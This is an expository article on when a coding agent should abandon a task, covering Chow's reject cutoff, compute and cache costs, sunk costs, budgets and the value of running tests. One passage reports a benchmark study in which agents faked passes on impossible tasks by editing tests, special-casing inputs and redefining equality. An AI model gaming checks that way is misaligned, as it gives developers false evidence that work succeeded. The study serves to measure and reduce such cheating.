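# When a Coding Agent Should Abandon a Task Partway: Optimal Stopping under Compute Costs

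## Abandoning a coding task partway, and the fixed cutoff for declining one

A coding agent is a large language model that can open files, edit them and run commands on a computer to complete a programming task. It works in a loop, issuing a command and reading the output before issuing the next one. Someone pays for every pass through the loop, whether or not the task gets done. Some tasks are beyond the agent, and some attempts go wrong early and never recover, so each pass brings a choice between continuing and giving up. Optimal stopping is the mathematical study of such choices. In these problems, a decision-maker learns more as a process unfolds and wants to end it at the point that gives the best result on average.

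A stopping rule specifies whether to continue or stop, given everything the decision-maker has observed so far. "Give up after 50 commands" is a stopping rule, and so is "give up once the chance of success falls below one in five". Rules that compare a chance of success with a fixed number go back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1957 and 1970 when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to give an answer. Because a coding agent can quit at any of dozens of points, while Chow's machine decides only once, the right point for the agent to give up differs from Chow's cutoff.

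### What happens in a run

A run, or trajectory, is one attempt by an agent at one task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced a 31-round run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a bug in astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The model planned in round 1. In round 10 it read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and in round 17 it wrote a debugging script. It ran tests in rounds 23 and 28, deleted its temporary files in round 28, and wrote a summary in round 31. Over 500 tasks, the same model spent about 30% of its rounds searching and reading code, 34% editing, 17% checking the result, and the rest on setting up and closing.

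Each of these rounds is a step, which consists of one model call, the command it issues, and the output that comes back. The price of a step is c. Using a single number is a simplification, because every call sends the model the whole conversation so far, and the provider charges for that text again, at a discount if it is cached. Bai and colleagues found that the discounted charges for cached text made up the largest part of the bill in every phase of the work.

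A run ends when the agent submits a patch (a set of changes to the code), aborts (stops without submitting anything), or hits a limit on steps, time or money.

Researchers mostly study such runs on benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from real GitHub issues. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes the format of these tasks as an underspecified request in plain language, with a test suite that the agent does not see. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench as a set of 89 hand-crafted tasks in sealed-off computing environments. These tasks include compiling code and configuring a system, and each has its own suite of checks.

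A patch counts only if it passes the hidden tests. Self-tests are tests the agent runs while working, often ones it wrote a few steps earlier. Passing them is evidence of success but not proof, since the agent may have misread the issue and written tests for the wrong behaviour. Nobody watching the run can therefore know the outcome before the end. At best, they can have a solve probability, p, which is the chance, given everything in the run so far, that the agent will solve the task if it continues.

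### What it costs to be unable to quit

Failed runs tend to cost more than successful ones. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares five language models on one software task under seven scaffoldings, the programs that pass commands and outputs between model and computer. The median failed run consumed 181,806 input tokens (the word fragments providers use to meter text), against 81,510 for the median completed run. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which covers four agents on bugs that need edits in several separate places, failed attempts cost between 1.3 and 5.4 times as much as successful ones. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* cites an average factor of four from SWE-Effi, a 2025 study of agents under limited resources. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) points to repeated views of the same files, retry loops, and text generated after the agent already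 has a passing solution as sources of expense.

None of these ratios measures how much a stopping rule would save. Hard tasks take longer whether or not the agent solves them, and a rule has to identify failing runs before they fail. The data of Bai and colleagues partly separate the effect of the task from differences between runs, because they ran each of eight models four times on every task. When they ranked the four runs by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. They also compared the 230 tasks that all eight models solved with the 100 that all eight failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens on the tasks that all eight failed, while Kimi-K2 used about two million extra. Bai and colleagues think the models probably can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task and stop.

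An agent that cannot decline a task wastes compute and also has to hand in something, which may be wrong or only appear to work. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often agents fake a pass. They altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, for instance by requiring a function to return 5 where the specification implies 4. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Since no solution that follows these instructions can pass, every pass means the agent cheated.

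On the SWE-bench version with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. The methods included editing the tests, writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected value, and redefining "equals" so that every comparison returns true. The agents received feedback after each failed submission and could try again, up to ten times. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

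These agents could see and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, so the result applies more to everyday programming, where the tests are in the repository, than to scores from hidden tests. Every altered task was also impossible by design, so flagging it was always right. An exit is only useful in general if the agent doesn't also take it on solvable tasks, and Zhong and colleagues report a relatively small loss of performance on the unaltered benchmark. When a task might be solvable, whether to take the exit depends on probabilities and payoffs, and Chow's rule is the simplest way to decide.

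### Deriving Chow's cutoff

Suppose the agent has a finished patch and must either submit it or decline. A correct patch earns R. A wrong one loses L, which covers the reviewer's time and whatever breaks if the patch gets through. Declining pays a. With a finished patch in hand, p is simply the chance that the patch is right, and submitting is worth

pR − (1 − p)L

on average. Submitting is at least as good as declining when this is no smaller than a. Collecting the terms in p gives p(R + L) − L ≥ a, and therefore

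p ≥ (a + L)/(R + L).

The right-hand side is the Chow cutoff. The running example sets R = 1, L = 1 and a = 0, so the cutoff is 0.5. A patch with a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the agent should submit it. A patch with a 30% chance is worth −0.4, so the agent should decline.

*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (Combes and Ferrie, 2015) states Chow's condition on the payoffs, which is that declining must carry a larger loss than a right answer and a smaller loss than a wrong one. Here, that means a lies strictly between −L and R, which keeps the cutoff strictly between 0 and 1. Combes and Ferrie count losses instead of gains, with 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and λ for declining. Their machine answers when its best hypothesis has a probability of at least 1 − λ, and the formula above gives the same cutoff when R = 0, L = 1 and a = −λ.

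The cutoff shifts a good deal with the payoffs:

| Situation | R | L | a | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A wrong patch is expensive to find and undo | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A person can take over cheaply | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Only solved tasks count | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that reports only the share of tasks solved scores agents by the last row. It doesn't penalize a wrong patch, so declining can never score higher than submitting, however poor the patch.

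According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had the rule for a fixed penalty on declining by 1957. His 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, covers the tradeoff between errors and refusals. If the probabilities are exactly right, then among all ways of declining a given share of cases, a cutoff on p leaves the fewest expected errors. Any other policy declines some case while answering another that is less likely to come out right, so swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors.

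Chow also derived a general relation between the error rate and the refusal rate. If the cutoff rises slightly from some value T, each newly declined case has a chance of about 1 − T of being wrong. At T = 0.5, declining another hundred such cases removes about fifty errors and gives up about fifty correct answers. Adding up these small changes gives the error rate from the refusal rate alone, without checking which answers were right.

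All of this assumes that R, L and a share a unit, and a developer may find it hard to measure a broken release and a declined task on the same scale. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) studied two ways to avoid this problem. One caps the average loss among answered cases and answers as many as possible. The other fixes the share of cases to answer and minimises the loss among them. They proved that the best policy in both is again a cutoff on expected loss, with a random choice for cases exactly at the cutoff. Chow's rule therefore keeps its form even without assigning a loss to declining, although something else must then determine the cutoff.

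### Which assumptions fail in a long run

The derivation holds for a decision-maker who chooses once, knows p, cannot gather more evidence, and gets the same payoff for declining at any point. A long coding run breaks at least three of these conditions and often all four.

The agent has to estimate p, and errors in the estimate cost money. If an estimator reports 0.6 for runs that succeed 40% of the time, a cutoff of 0.5 lets them all through at an average loss of 0.2 each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain such errors. It proposed a separate cutoff for each class of answer. On optical and radar remote-sensing images of farmland, separate cutoffs gave higher accuracy than a single one, but the researchers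 tuned both methods on the test data, so the size of the gain is hard to trust. For a coding agent, shifting a single cutoff can correct an estimator that is too optimistic about every kind of task, but not one that is too optimistic about some kinds and too pessimistic about others.

The agent can also decide repeatedly whether to continue. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) apply a cutoff at every token while a language model writes out its reasoning on a mathematics problem. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and quitting earns a fixed amount, a. The model quits as soon as its estimated chance of success drops below a, which is Chow's cutoff with R = 1 and L = 0. They argue that a single check at a preset position is not enough, because how early one can tell whether a solution will succeed differs from problem to problem. In their test on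 olympiad problems, the small model Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When it was free to abandon 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% under the baseline methods.

That experiment used small models and no tools, and the proofs behind it have an exception that matters more for coding. Repeated checking can do worse than a single later check if a run that looks bad now may still recover. In that case, a low p halfway through a run is not enough reason to quit, because the option to quit later is itself valuable.

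A benchmark can fix the payoff for declining, so that an abort scores zero whether it comes at step 3 or step 90, but outside benchmarks the payoff depends on what the agent has already done. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office and travel tasks, each pair with one version to carry out and a nearly identical one to decline. In 37% of the pairs, the reason to decline became apparent only after the agent had started using its tools. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while a model that always acted or always refused would score zero. In one failure the paper describes, an agent cancels a customer's flight, finds that it cannot make the new booking, and only then gives up.

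Declining before the cancellation would have done little harm. Afterwards, a is well below zero, as it is for a coding agent that stops halfway through converting a live database. If a falls to −0.6 while R and L stay at 1, the cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.2, so the damage already done makes it worth continuing at a much lower chance of success. Partial work that a person can use raises both a and the cutoff.

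Chow's machine has all its evidence when it decides, but a coding agent has to run the tests to find out whether its fix works. That takes another step, at compute cost c, and the same step may also bring the fix closer. Partway through a run, the agent is therefore choosing between stopping now and continuing for more work and more information, but the cutoff (a + L)/(R + L) does not include c.

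## How compute costs and partial progress move the cutoff

Suppose an agent partway through a run has K more steps to take, each at price c, and will submit whatever patch it has at the end. Finishing is worth

pR − (1 − p)L − cK

on average, while aborting now is worth a. The agent should therefore continue when

p ≥ (a + L + cK)/(R + L).

The right-hand side is the finish-or-quit cutoff. With no steps left, K is zero and the formula reduces to Chow's. Each remaining step adds c/(R + L). *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) has the same term in the cutoff it derives for handing a task to a stronger model.

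In the running example, R = 1, L = 1 and a = 0 as before, but c is now 0.01, so each step costs a hundredth of what a solved task is worth. The cutoff is 1.3/2 = 0.65 with 30 steps left and 0.55 with 10 left. If the solve probability stays at 0.6, the run isn't worth finishing with 30 steps left but is with 10 left, because progress has lowered the cutoff. With 100 steps left, the cutoff reaches 1 because the remaining steps would cost as much as the whole reward.

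Future costs have different effects under the payoffs considered for Chow's rule:

| Situation | No steps left (Chow) | 10 steps left | 30 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| A wrong patch is expensive (L = 3) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| A person can take over cheaply (a = 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Only solved tasks count (L = 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The last row changes the most. A benchmark that doesn't penalize wrong patches gives an agent no reason to decline, but a charge for each step does. When the penalty for a wrong patch is large, the cutoff starts high and moves less, because the same compute cost is small relative to the other stakes.

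### When failing runs take longer

A single K is too simple when failing takes more steps than succeeding. Let K1 be the number of steps left if the run is going to succeed and K0 the number left if it is going to fail. Success then pays R − cK1 and failure pays −(L + cK0). Weighting these by p and 1 − p and comparing the total with a gives

p ≥ (a + L + cK0)/(R + L + c(K0 − K1)).

With K1 = 20 and K0 = 40, the cutoff is 1.4/2.2, or about 0.64. Using the midpoint of 30 steps in the simpler formula gives 0.65, which is slightly too high because, at a solve probability of 0.64, the agent is more likely to take 20 steps than 40, and the expected number is about 27. The error grows with the gap between K1 and K0. If success takes 10 more steps and failure takes 100, the correct cutoff is 0.69, while the midpoint gives 0.78.

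A step limit affects K0 directly. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, allowed one of their agents up to 250 steps. Suppose an agent at step 50 will either succeed within 20 steps or get stuck and hit the limit without producing a patch. There is no wrong patch to deal with, so L is zero. With a limit of 250 steps, the cutoff is 2/2.8, or about 0.71. With a limit of 100, it is 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38. The tighter limit lowers the cutoff because a stuck agent uses less compute before it is stopped. On other tasks, the tighter limit will also cut off some runs that would have succeeded, and p has to account for that.

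### Why money already spent cancels

None of these formulas includes s, the amount the run has already cost, because it doesn't affect the decision to finish or quit. Finishing leaves the payer with pR − (1 − p)L − cK − s, and quitting leaves a − s, so s cancels out of the difference.

An agent should always make the same choice in two runs with the same solve probability p and the same remaining cost, however many steps it has already used. For example, two runs each have p = 0.6 and 10 steps to go, but one has used 10 steps and the other 90. In the first run, the expected total is 0 if the agent finishes and −0.1 if it quits. In the second, the totals are −0.8 and −0.9. Finishing is better by 0.1 in both, even though the second run has a negative expected total either way. With 30 steps to go, quitting is better by 0.1 in both.

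Money already spent on a run cancels out of the decision even if no one puts a price on a solved task. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) judges agents by cost per successful run, the total bill for all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a team expects to average $4 by this measure, and a run needs another $1 to finish and has a 0.3 probability of solving its task. Such runs add successes at an average of $3.33 each, so finishing the run lowers the team's average. At a probability of 0.2, the added successes average $5 each, and finishing raises the team's average. If the run has already cost $10, that money is in the total bill whether or not the run is finished.

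Past spending can still change p, K or c, and through them the decision. The most obvious case is work that shortens what remains, as when the cutoff fell from 0.65 to 0.55. It's the remaining distance that counts, and the number of steps taken is a poor measure of it. When Bai and colleagues compared cheap and expensive runs of the same task, repeated viewing and editing of the same files rose sharply in the expensive ones. Twenty steps spent rereading a file may leave K where it was. (Failure so far is also evidence about p, which is a separate matter from its cost.)

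### Hard budgets

Under a hard budget, past spending also matters because it leaves less money for the rest of the run. The relevant p is then the chance of solving the task with the money that remains.

Suppose a run would succeed 70% of the time with an unlimited budget. Half of the successes need 10 more steps and half need 30, while failures take 30. If the budget runs out first, the agent submits whatever patch it has. If the budget still covers 30 steps, finishing is worth 0.17, so the agent should continue. If it covers only 20, the slower successes become failures, p drops to 0.35, and finishing is worth about −0.47, so the agent should quit. The best choice can therefore differ between two runs at the same stage of the same work if one has overspent and has less budget left. The amount already spent still cancels out when comparing continuing with quitting.

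*BAGEN* (2026) puts this question to a language model partway through SWE-bench runs. The prompt gives the number of turns completed, the tokens used in each (excluding reused history) and the token budget for the whole task. The model must give a range for the tokens still needed or answer "impossible". Its instructions prioritize judging whether the task can still finish over giving a narrow range. This is sensible for stopping decisions, because an error of a few thousand tokens matters little unless it changes whether the run fits the budget.

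The terms of the budget also affect c. If a developer has prepaid for a quota and loses whatever is left over, c is zero until the quota runs short. The cutoff in the running example then returns to 0.5, and the limit matters only through its effect on p. If the quota has to cover other tasks too, c is the value those tasks could have gained from the step, which may exceed its billed price.

### How providers price a step

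Past work also changes the price of the next step by making the conversation longer. Providers charge separate rates for input they process afresh, input reused from a cache, and output. The cache stores the results of processing earlier text, which the provider can reuse if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. For GPT-6 Astra prompts of ordinary length, OpenAI's prices per million tokens are $10 for fresh input, $12.50 for input it also writes to the cache, $1 for input it reads from the cache, and $50 for output.

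The price of a step is the sum of each of these token counts times its rate. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a record of how 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, reports medians of about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens per step. A step with these median counts costs about 14 cents at the Astra prices if the provider writes the new text to the cache. About 12 of those cents are for rereading the conversation.

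Anything the agent reads therefore keeps costing money for the rest of the run. Weinberger and Hozez calculate a token's total cost from when it enters the context. Writing it to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later call that rereads it adds a tenth of the normal price. A token that arrives 30 calls before the end costs 4.25 times the normal price, while one that arrives on the last call costs 1.25 times. For a file of 10,000 tokens at the Astra rates, the agent pays 12.5 cents when it opens the file and another cent at each later step. Quitting avoids the cost of future rereads, but the 12.5 cents and the cost of the rereads so far are sunk.

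When the context grows, the cost of continuing is the sum of the prices of the future steps, rather than cK. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, including 400 tokens of output. At Astra rates, the next 30 steps cost about $2.82 starting from a context of 20,000 tokens and about $5.82 starting from 120,000. If a solved task is worth $20, a wrong patch costs $20 and quitting pays nothing, the cutoff is 0.57 for the shorter context and 0.65 for the longer one.

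Prices can also jump as the prompt grows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists doubled input and cache rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens. With the median amounts of new input and output, a step with 260,000 cached tokens costs about 28 cents, and one with 280,000 costs about 60. Pauses can also raise the cost, because providers don't keep cached text indefinitely. *TokTier* (2026), which reanalyses the *TraceLab* data, found that the cached share of a step averaged 96% after a gap of under a minute, 70% after 5 to 15 minutes and 17% after more than an hour. If the whole cache has expired, the 14-cent step costs about $1.51, so the first step after a long break may cost as much as the next ten.

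The cache discount affects how strongly context growth raises the cutoff. Anthropic charges between 2.5% and 10% of the normal input price for reading cached text, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues served open models themselves, but at the 2.5% rate, cached text would have accounted for 18–30% of the bill for their experiments, compared with 90–95% with no discount. Run length also matters. Weinberger and Hozez attributed about 75% of the cost of their benchmark runs, which averaged about ten calls, to the system prompt and tool definitions that Claude Code sends with every call. In runs that short, most of the cost of a step is fixed, so a constant c is a fair approximation, but it becomes a poor one as the history outgrows the fixed part.

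Deleting old command output shortens the context for later steps, but it can raise the total cost, because the cache matches text only up to the first change and the provider has to process everything after the deletion again. In a worked example from Yang and colleagues, an agent deletes 1,000 tokens that have another 5,000 after them. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the agent needs 45 further steps to recover the cost of the deletion. When Yang and colleagues hid all but the latest ten outputs from two models, costs fell by 19% and 25% without a cache discount but rose by 116% and 87% with cached text at a tenth of the price. On real bills, Weinberger and Hozez found that the most aggressive compression removed 38% of the tokens in tool output but raised the cost by 6.8%. An agent that may soon quit has even less reason to delete old output, because it may stop before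 the savings cover the added cost.

### Measured spending, and the difficulty of forecasting it

At list prices, the average step in the *TraceLab* data cost 11 cents and the median step 7 cents. A user request, which took about nine steps on average, cost $1.01 on average and 33 cents at the median. A whole session, which can contain many requests, cost $9.70 on average and 61 cents at the median. The average is so much higher because a few very long sessions account for much of the spending. The developers in the data were the researchers and their colleagues, so costs may differ at other workplaces.

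In the running example, c = 0.01 means that a solved task is worth $11 if a step costs 11 cents. For a task worth $100, with a loss of $100 from a wrong patch, 30 steps cost $3.30 and raise the cutoff only from 0.50 to about 0.52. Token costs are a strong reason to quit when solving the task is worth little, the run is long or token prices are high. When a solved task saves a developer hours of work, the damage from a wrong patch matters far more than token costs.

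Tokens may not be the largest cost, however. An average step in the same data took about 28 seconds, including both model and tool time. If someone who earns $60 an hour does nothing but wait, each step costs another 47 cents, over four times the token cost. If they work on something else, the cost of waiting may be close to zero. A cutoff based only on token costs will be too low for someone who just waits.

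The agent also has to estimate how much more it will spend. Bai and colleagues found that, on average, the most expensive of four runs on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and total tokens differed by up to 30 times. Tasks that cost more on average also varied more from run to run. Human ratings of difficulty are only a rough guide. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

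To set the finish-or-quit cutoff, the agent needs only the expected remaining cost, or separate expectations for success and failure, because costs are subtracted from the payoffs. Random variation around those expectations does not change the cutoff, but a systematic error in them does. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to inspect each task and forecast their own token use before starting. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. If an agent with 30 steps left expects only 15, it uses a cutoff of 0.575 instead of 0.65 and finishes runs that it should abandon.

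The forecast itself cost less than 6% as much as the task with GPT-5.2 and 32% as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With two older Claude models, it cost more than twice as much as the task, which is more than any stopping rule could save.

Those forecasts were made before the first step, when the agent had the least information. *TokenCast* (2026) also covers forecasts made during a run, which use the history so far as evidence of how much work remains. It excludes the tokens of completed calls from the amount to forecast, as the cutoff requires. It also includes runs that end in failure or at a limit, which is right for an agent deciding whether to continue, because those runs use compute too.

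### When partial work has value of its own

In the discussion so far, progress has made quitting less attractive because it leaves fewer steps to pay for. But progress can also raise a, the value of quitting, for example when an agent has fixed two of three broken functions and a developer can use the unfinished patch.

Suppose a run goes from 30 steps left to 10, and the partial patch is now worth 0.2. Having fewer steps left lowers the cutoff by 0.10 and the higher a raises it by 0.10, so it stays at 0.65. If the partial patch is worth 0.3, the cutoff rises to 0.70. In general, progress raises the cutoff when it adds more to a than it subtracts from the remaining compute cost. The same steps will often have raised p as well, so progress that raises the cutoff isn't necessarily a bad sign for the run.

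The calculation assumes that the agent loses the partial patch if it continues, but it can save a copy and submit that if the full attempt fails. If the agent could always recognise failure at the end, continuing would risk only the compute, and the cutoff would be cK/(R − a). With 10 steps left and a partial patch worth 0.2, that is 0.1/0.8, or about 0.13. Because the tests are hidden, the agent usually can't be certain whether its patch failed, so the true cutoff is between 0.13 and 0.65, depending on how well it can tell a failed patch from a good one.

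Sometimes the patch is already complete and the agent is still checking or improving it. The alternative to continuing is then to submit at once. Let q be the chance that the current patch is right and p the chance that the final one will be. Submitting now is worth qR − (1 − q)L, which takes the place of a in the comparison, and the agent should continue when

p − q ≥ cK/(R + L).

In the running example, 10 more steps are worth taking only if they raise the chance of success by at least 0.05. If the patch has a 90% chance of being right and the extra steps would bring it to 92%, the agent should submit now. The final p of 0.92 is far above the finish-or-quit cutoff of 0.55, but the gain of 0.02 is too small to justify the extra compute.

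*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy of this kind for coding agents, without a separate penalty for wrong patches. The agent stops when the value of the current patch is at least the expected value of the final patch minus the expected remaining cost. Two statistical models estimate the current and final patches' chances of success from features such as the number of changes to the patch and whether it has passed a self-test. The expected remaining cost is the average remaining cost of earlier runs at a similar step.

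If the current patch is poor, aborting may be better than submitting it. At q = 0.3, submitting is worth −0.4 and aborting is worth 0, so the agent should compare continuing with aborting. The cutoff with 10 steps left is again 0.55.

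## The value of waiting for more evidence

The finish-or-quit cutoff assumes that the agent either abandons the run now or takes every remaining step and submits. In practice, the agent can take five more steps, look at the output, and abandon the run then. This option makes continuing worth more, so the cutoff is too high whenever the next few steps will reveal enough about the outcome to change the decision.

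### Solving the problem backwards

Let V(k, p) be the value of a run with k steps left and solve probability p, provided the agent makes the best choice now and at every later step. With no steps left, the agent submits or declines, as in Chow's problem:

V(0, p) = max{a, pR − (1 − p)L}.

With k steps left, it can abort for a or pay c for another step. The output of that step changes the solve probability to some new value p′, and the agent faces the same problem again with one step fewer:

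V(k, p) = max{a, E[V(k − 1, p′)] − c}.

E is the average over the step's possible results. The second term in the brackets is the continuation value, and the agent should abort when this value is below a.

The value of a step depends on what the agent would do after it, so we calculate values backward from the end of the run. We use V(0, p), which is known for every p, to compute V(1, p), then use V(1, p) to compute V(2, p), and so on. Working backward can take a huge amount of computation. According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's online textbook on optimal stopping, 20 stages with ten possible observations at each are already too many, because the solution needs a separate value for every possible history. The equations above avoid this by summarizing the whole history with the single number p. This is a simplification for a coding agent, because two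 runs can both have p = 0.5 when only one of them is about to run a decisive test.

### Why waiting can pay when the forecast has no drift

On average, p′ equals p. If the agent expected the next step to raise its solve probability, it would already have reason to raise that probability. A process with this property is called a martingale. The true probability has this property, but an estimator's forecasts may not. If the forecasts fall on average as runs go on, the early ones were too high.

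Waiting can be worthwhile even though the agent can't expect p to improve. For example, take R = 1, L = 1, a = 0 and c = 0.01 as before, with 30 steps left and p = 0.55. Finishing regardless of what happens is worth 0.55 − 0.45 − 0.30 = −0.20, and quitting is worth 0, so an agent following the finish-or-quit rule would quit.

Now suppose the next 5 steps include a self-test. It passes with probability 0.9 in runs that will succeed and 0.2 in runs that will fail. After the test, 25 steps remain.

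| Test result | Chance of this result | New solve probability | Value of finishing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.585 | 0.85 | 0.44 | Finish |
| Fail | 0.415 | 0.13 | −0.98 | Quit |

The average of the two new solve probabilities, weighted by their chances, is still 0.55. But the agent only finishes the task after a pass, so the expected value before subtracting the cost of the test is 0.585 × 0.44, or about 0.26. Subtracting 0.05 for the test's five steps leaves about 0.21, so running the test and then deciding is better than either quitting now or finishing without the test.

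The option value is the difference between +0.21 and −0.20, about 0.41. All of it comes from runs in which the test fails, where the agent avoids an expected loss of 0.98. A failed test lowers p by more than a passed test raises it, but the agent's payoff can't fall below a, except by the amount spent on the test. Shaikh similarly notes that an option on a share has value even if the share price is a martingale.

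For other values of p, running the test and finishing only after a pass is worth 0.925p − 0.30. This is positive when p is above about 0.32, so the cutoff falls from 0.65 to 0.32, below even Chow's 0.5. At p = 0.4, an agent with 30 steps left and this test coming up should therefore carry on, although it should decline to submit a finished patch with the same p.

### What a test is worth

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, explained in 1966 how to calculate the value of information. The UBC Wiki defines this value as the most a decision-maker would pay for the information, and distinguishes perfect information, or clairvoyance, from imperfect information. In the example, the test result is worth 0.26 before subtracting the cost of getting it. A perfect test, which would pass in every run that would succeed and in no others, would be worth 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.41,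 which is the most any test at that point in the run can be worth.

A weak test may not be worth running. If it passed in 60% of the runs that will succeed and 40% of those that will fail, the result would be worth only 0.02, less than the steps' cost of 0.05, and the agent should quit at once. A strong test can also be worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. With the original test, the agent would finish even after a failure if p is above about 0.93, and would quit even after a pass if p is below about 0.27.

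If the original test came after 25 steps instead of 5, running it and then deciding would be worth about 0.13 instead of 0.21, because the agent would have used most of the run's compute before learning that it should have quit. Other things being equal, an agent that can choose the order of its work should therefore run an informative test early.

So far the test has been part of the work. If it takes 5 additional steps that do nothing to fix the bug, the agent has three choices, and the best one depends on p:

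- Below about 0.35, it should quit.
- Between about 0.35 and 0.89, it should run the test and then decide.
- Above about 0.89, it should skip the test and finish.

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced rules of this kind in 1945. His sequential test compares two hypotheses and keeps taking observations while the evidence lies between two limits. In 1948, he and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the test optimal for the basic testing problem. Shaikh treats the decision to continue or hand over as the same kind of problem, with a deadline and unequal costs added.

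### When the agent can see that it has succeeded

The agent can also learn without any special test, just from not having succeeded yet. Suppose a task is either solvable or not, and the agent recognises a solution when it finds one, for example because the deciding tests are in the repository. Each step solves a solvable task with probability h. The agent won't submit a wrong patch, so L drops out.

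Let b be the agent's belief that the task is solvable. One more step brings in R with probability bh and costs c, so it pays for itself when bhR is at least c. The agent should quit once

b < c/(hR).

Each fruitless step lowers b to b(1 − h)/(1 − bh). With h = 0.05, c = 0.01 and R = 1, the cutoff is 0.2. Starting from b = 0.5, the belief is still just above 0.2 after 27 fruitless steps and falls to 0.19 after 28, so the agent quits there. Fixed limits on either side do worse:

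| Give up after | Chance of solving | Average steps used | Value of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.20 | 9.0 | 0.11 |
| 28 steps | 0.38 | 21.6 | 0.16 |
| 50 steps | 0.46 | 34.2 | 0.12 |
| 100 steps | 0.50 | 59.9 | −0.10 |

An agent that always uses 100 steps solves nearly every solvable task but still loses money. With the best step limit, about 12% of all runs are false aborts, in which the agent stops working on a task it would eventually have solved. This limit is still the best because finding those solutions would cost more than they are worth.

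A slower agent should give up sooner. If h is 0.025, the cutoff doubles to 0.4 and the agent quits after 17 failed steps. Each failure is weaker evidence about whether the task is solvable, but each further step is also less likely to solve it.

This is a one-place version of an old search problem. In *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, Ross (1969) considered an object hidden in one of several boxes. Each box has its own search cost, reward, and chance that a search will find the object if it is there. Ross proved that the best strategy either searches a box with the highest ratio of success chance to cost or never searches such boxes. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds a place that nobody can search, which corresponds to an unsolvable task, and a penalty for giving up without the object.

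Having several places to search changes how quickly the agent should become pessimistic. Suppose a bug is in file A with probability 0.5, in file B with probability 0.3, and beyond the agent's reach with probability 0.2. If each step in the right file has a 0.05 chance of finding the bug, ten fruitless steps in file A lower the probability for A to about 0.37 and raise it to about 0.38 for B and 0.25 for the unreachable place. The agent should now turn to B, where each step is more likely to succeed than it would have been at the start.

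In a standard model of experimentation, the searcher gives up in finite time as failures accumulate. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) instead models a searcher with infinitely many differing projects. Losing faith in one project makes the searcher more optimistic about the unexplored ones, so the search may never end. A coding agent doesn't have infinitely many ideas to try, but the model shows why the number of failed attempts is a poor reason to quit unless those failures are also evidence against the remaining ideas.

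### When looking one step ahead is enough

The cutoff c/(hR) came from comparing two choices: quit now, or take one more step and then quit. This comparison ignores everything the agent might do after that step, so it is wrong in general. In the self-test example, the first four of the five steps reveal nothing. An agent that looked only one step ahead would see a cost of 0.01 and no benefit, and would quit a run worth 0.21.

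The one-step rule is exactly optimal, though, when the agent is searching for a solution to a single task. The belief b only falls while the search fails, so once another step isn't worth the compute, no later step will be either. A stopping problem is called monotone if, once the one-step rule's condition for stopping is met, it stays met whatever the agent observes. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) traces the idea to papers by Chow and Robbins from 1961 and 1963. (This is the probabilist Y. S. Chow, not the C. K. Chow of the reject rule.) Chow and Robbins's 1971 book with David Siegmund lists many examples.

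The proof works backward from the step limit. If the one-step rule calls for stopping now in a monotone problem, it also calls for stopping at every later point. Just before the last step, the rule must be right because only one step remains. One step earlier, the agent would stop at the next point, so looking one step ahead again covers everything that could happen. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the present.

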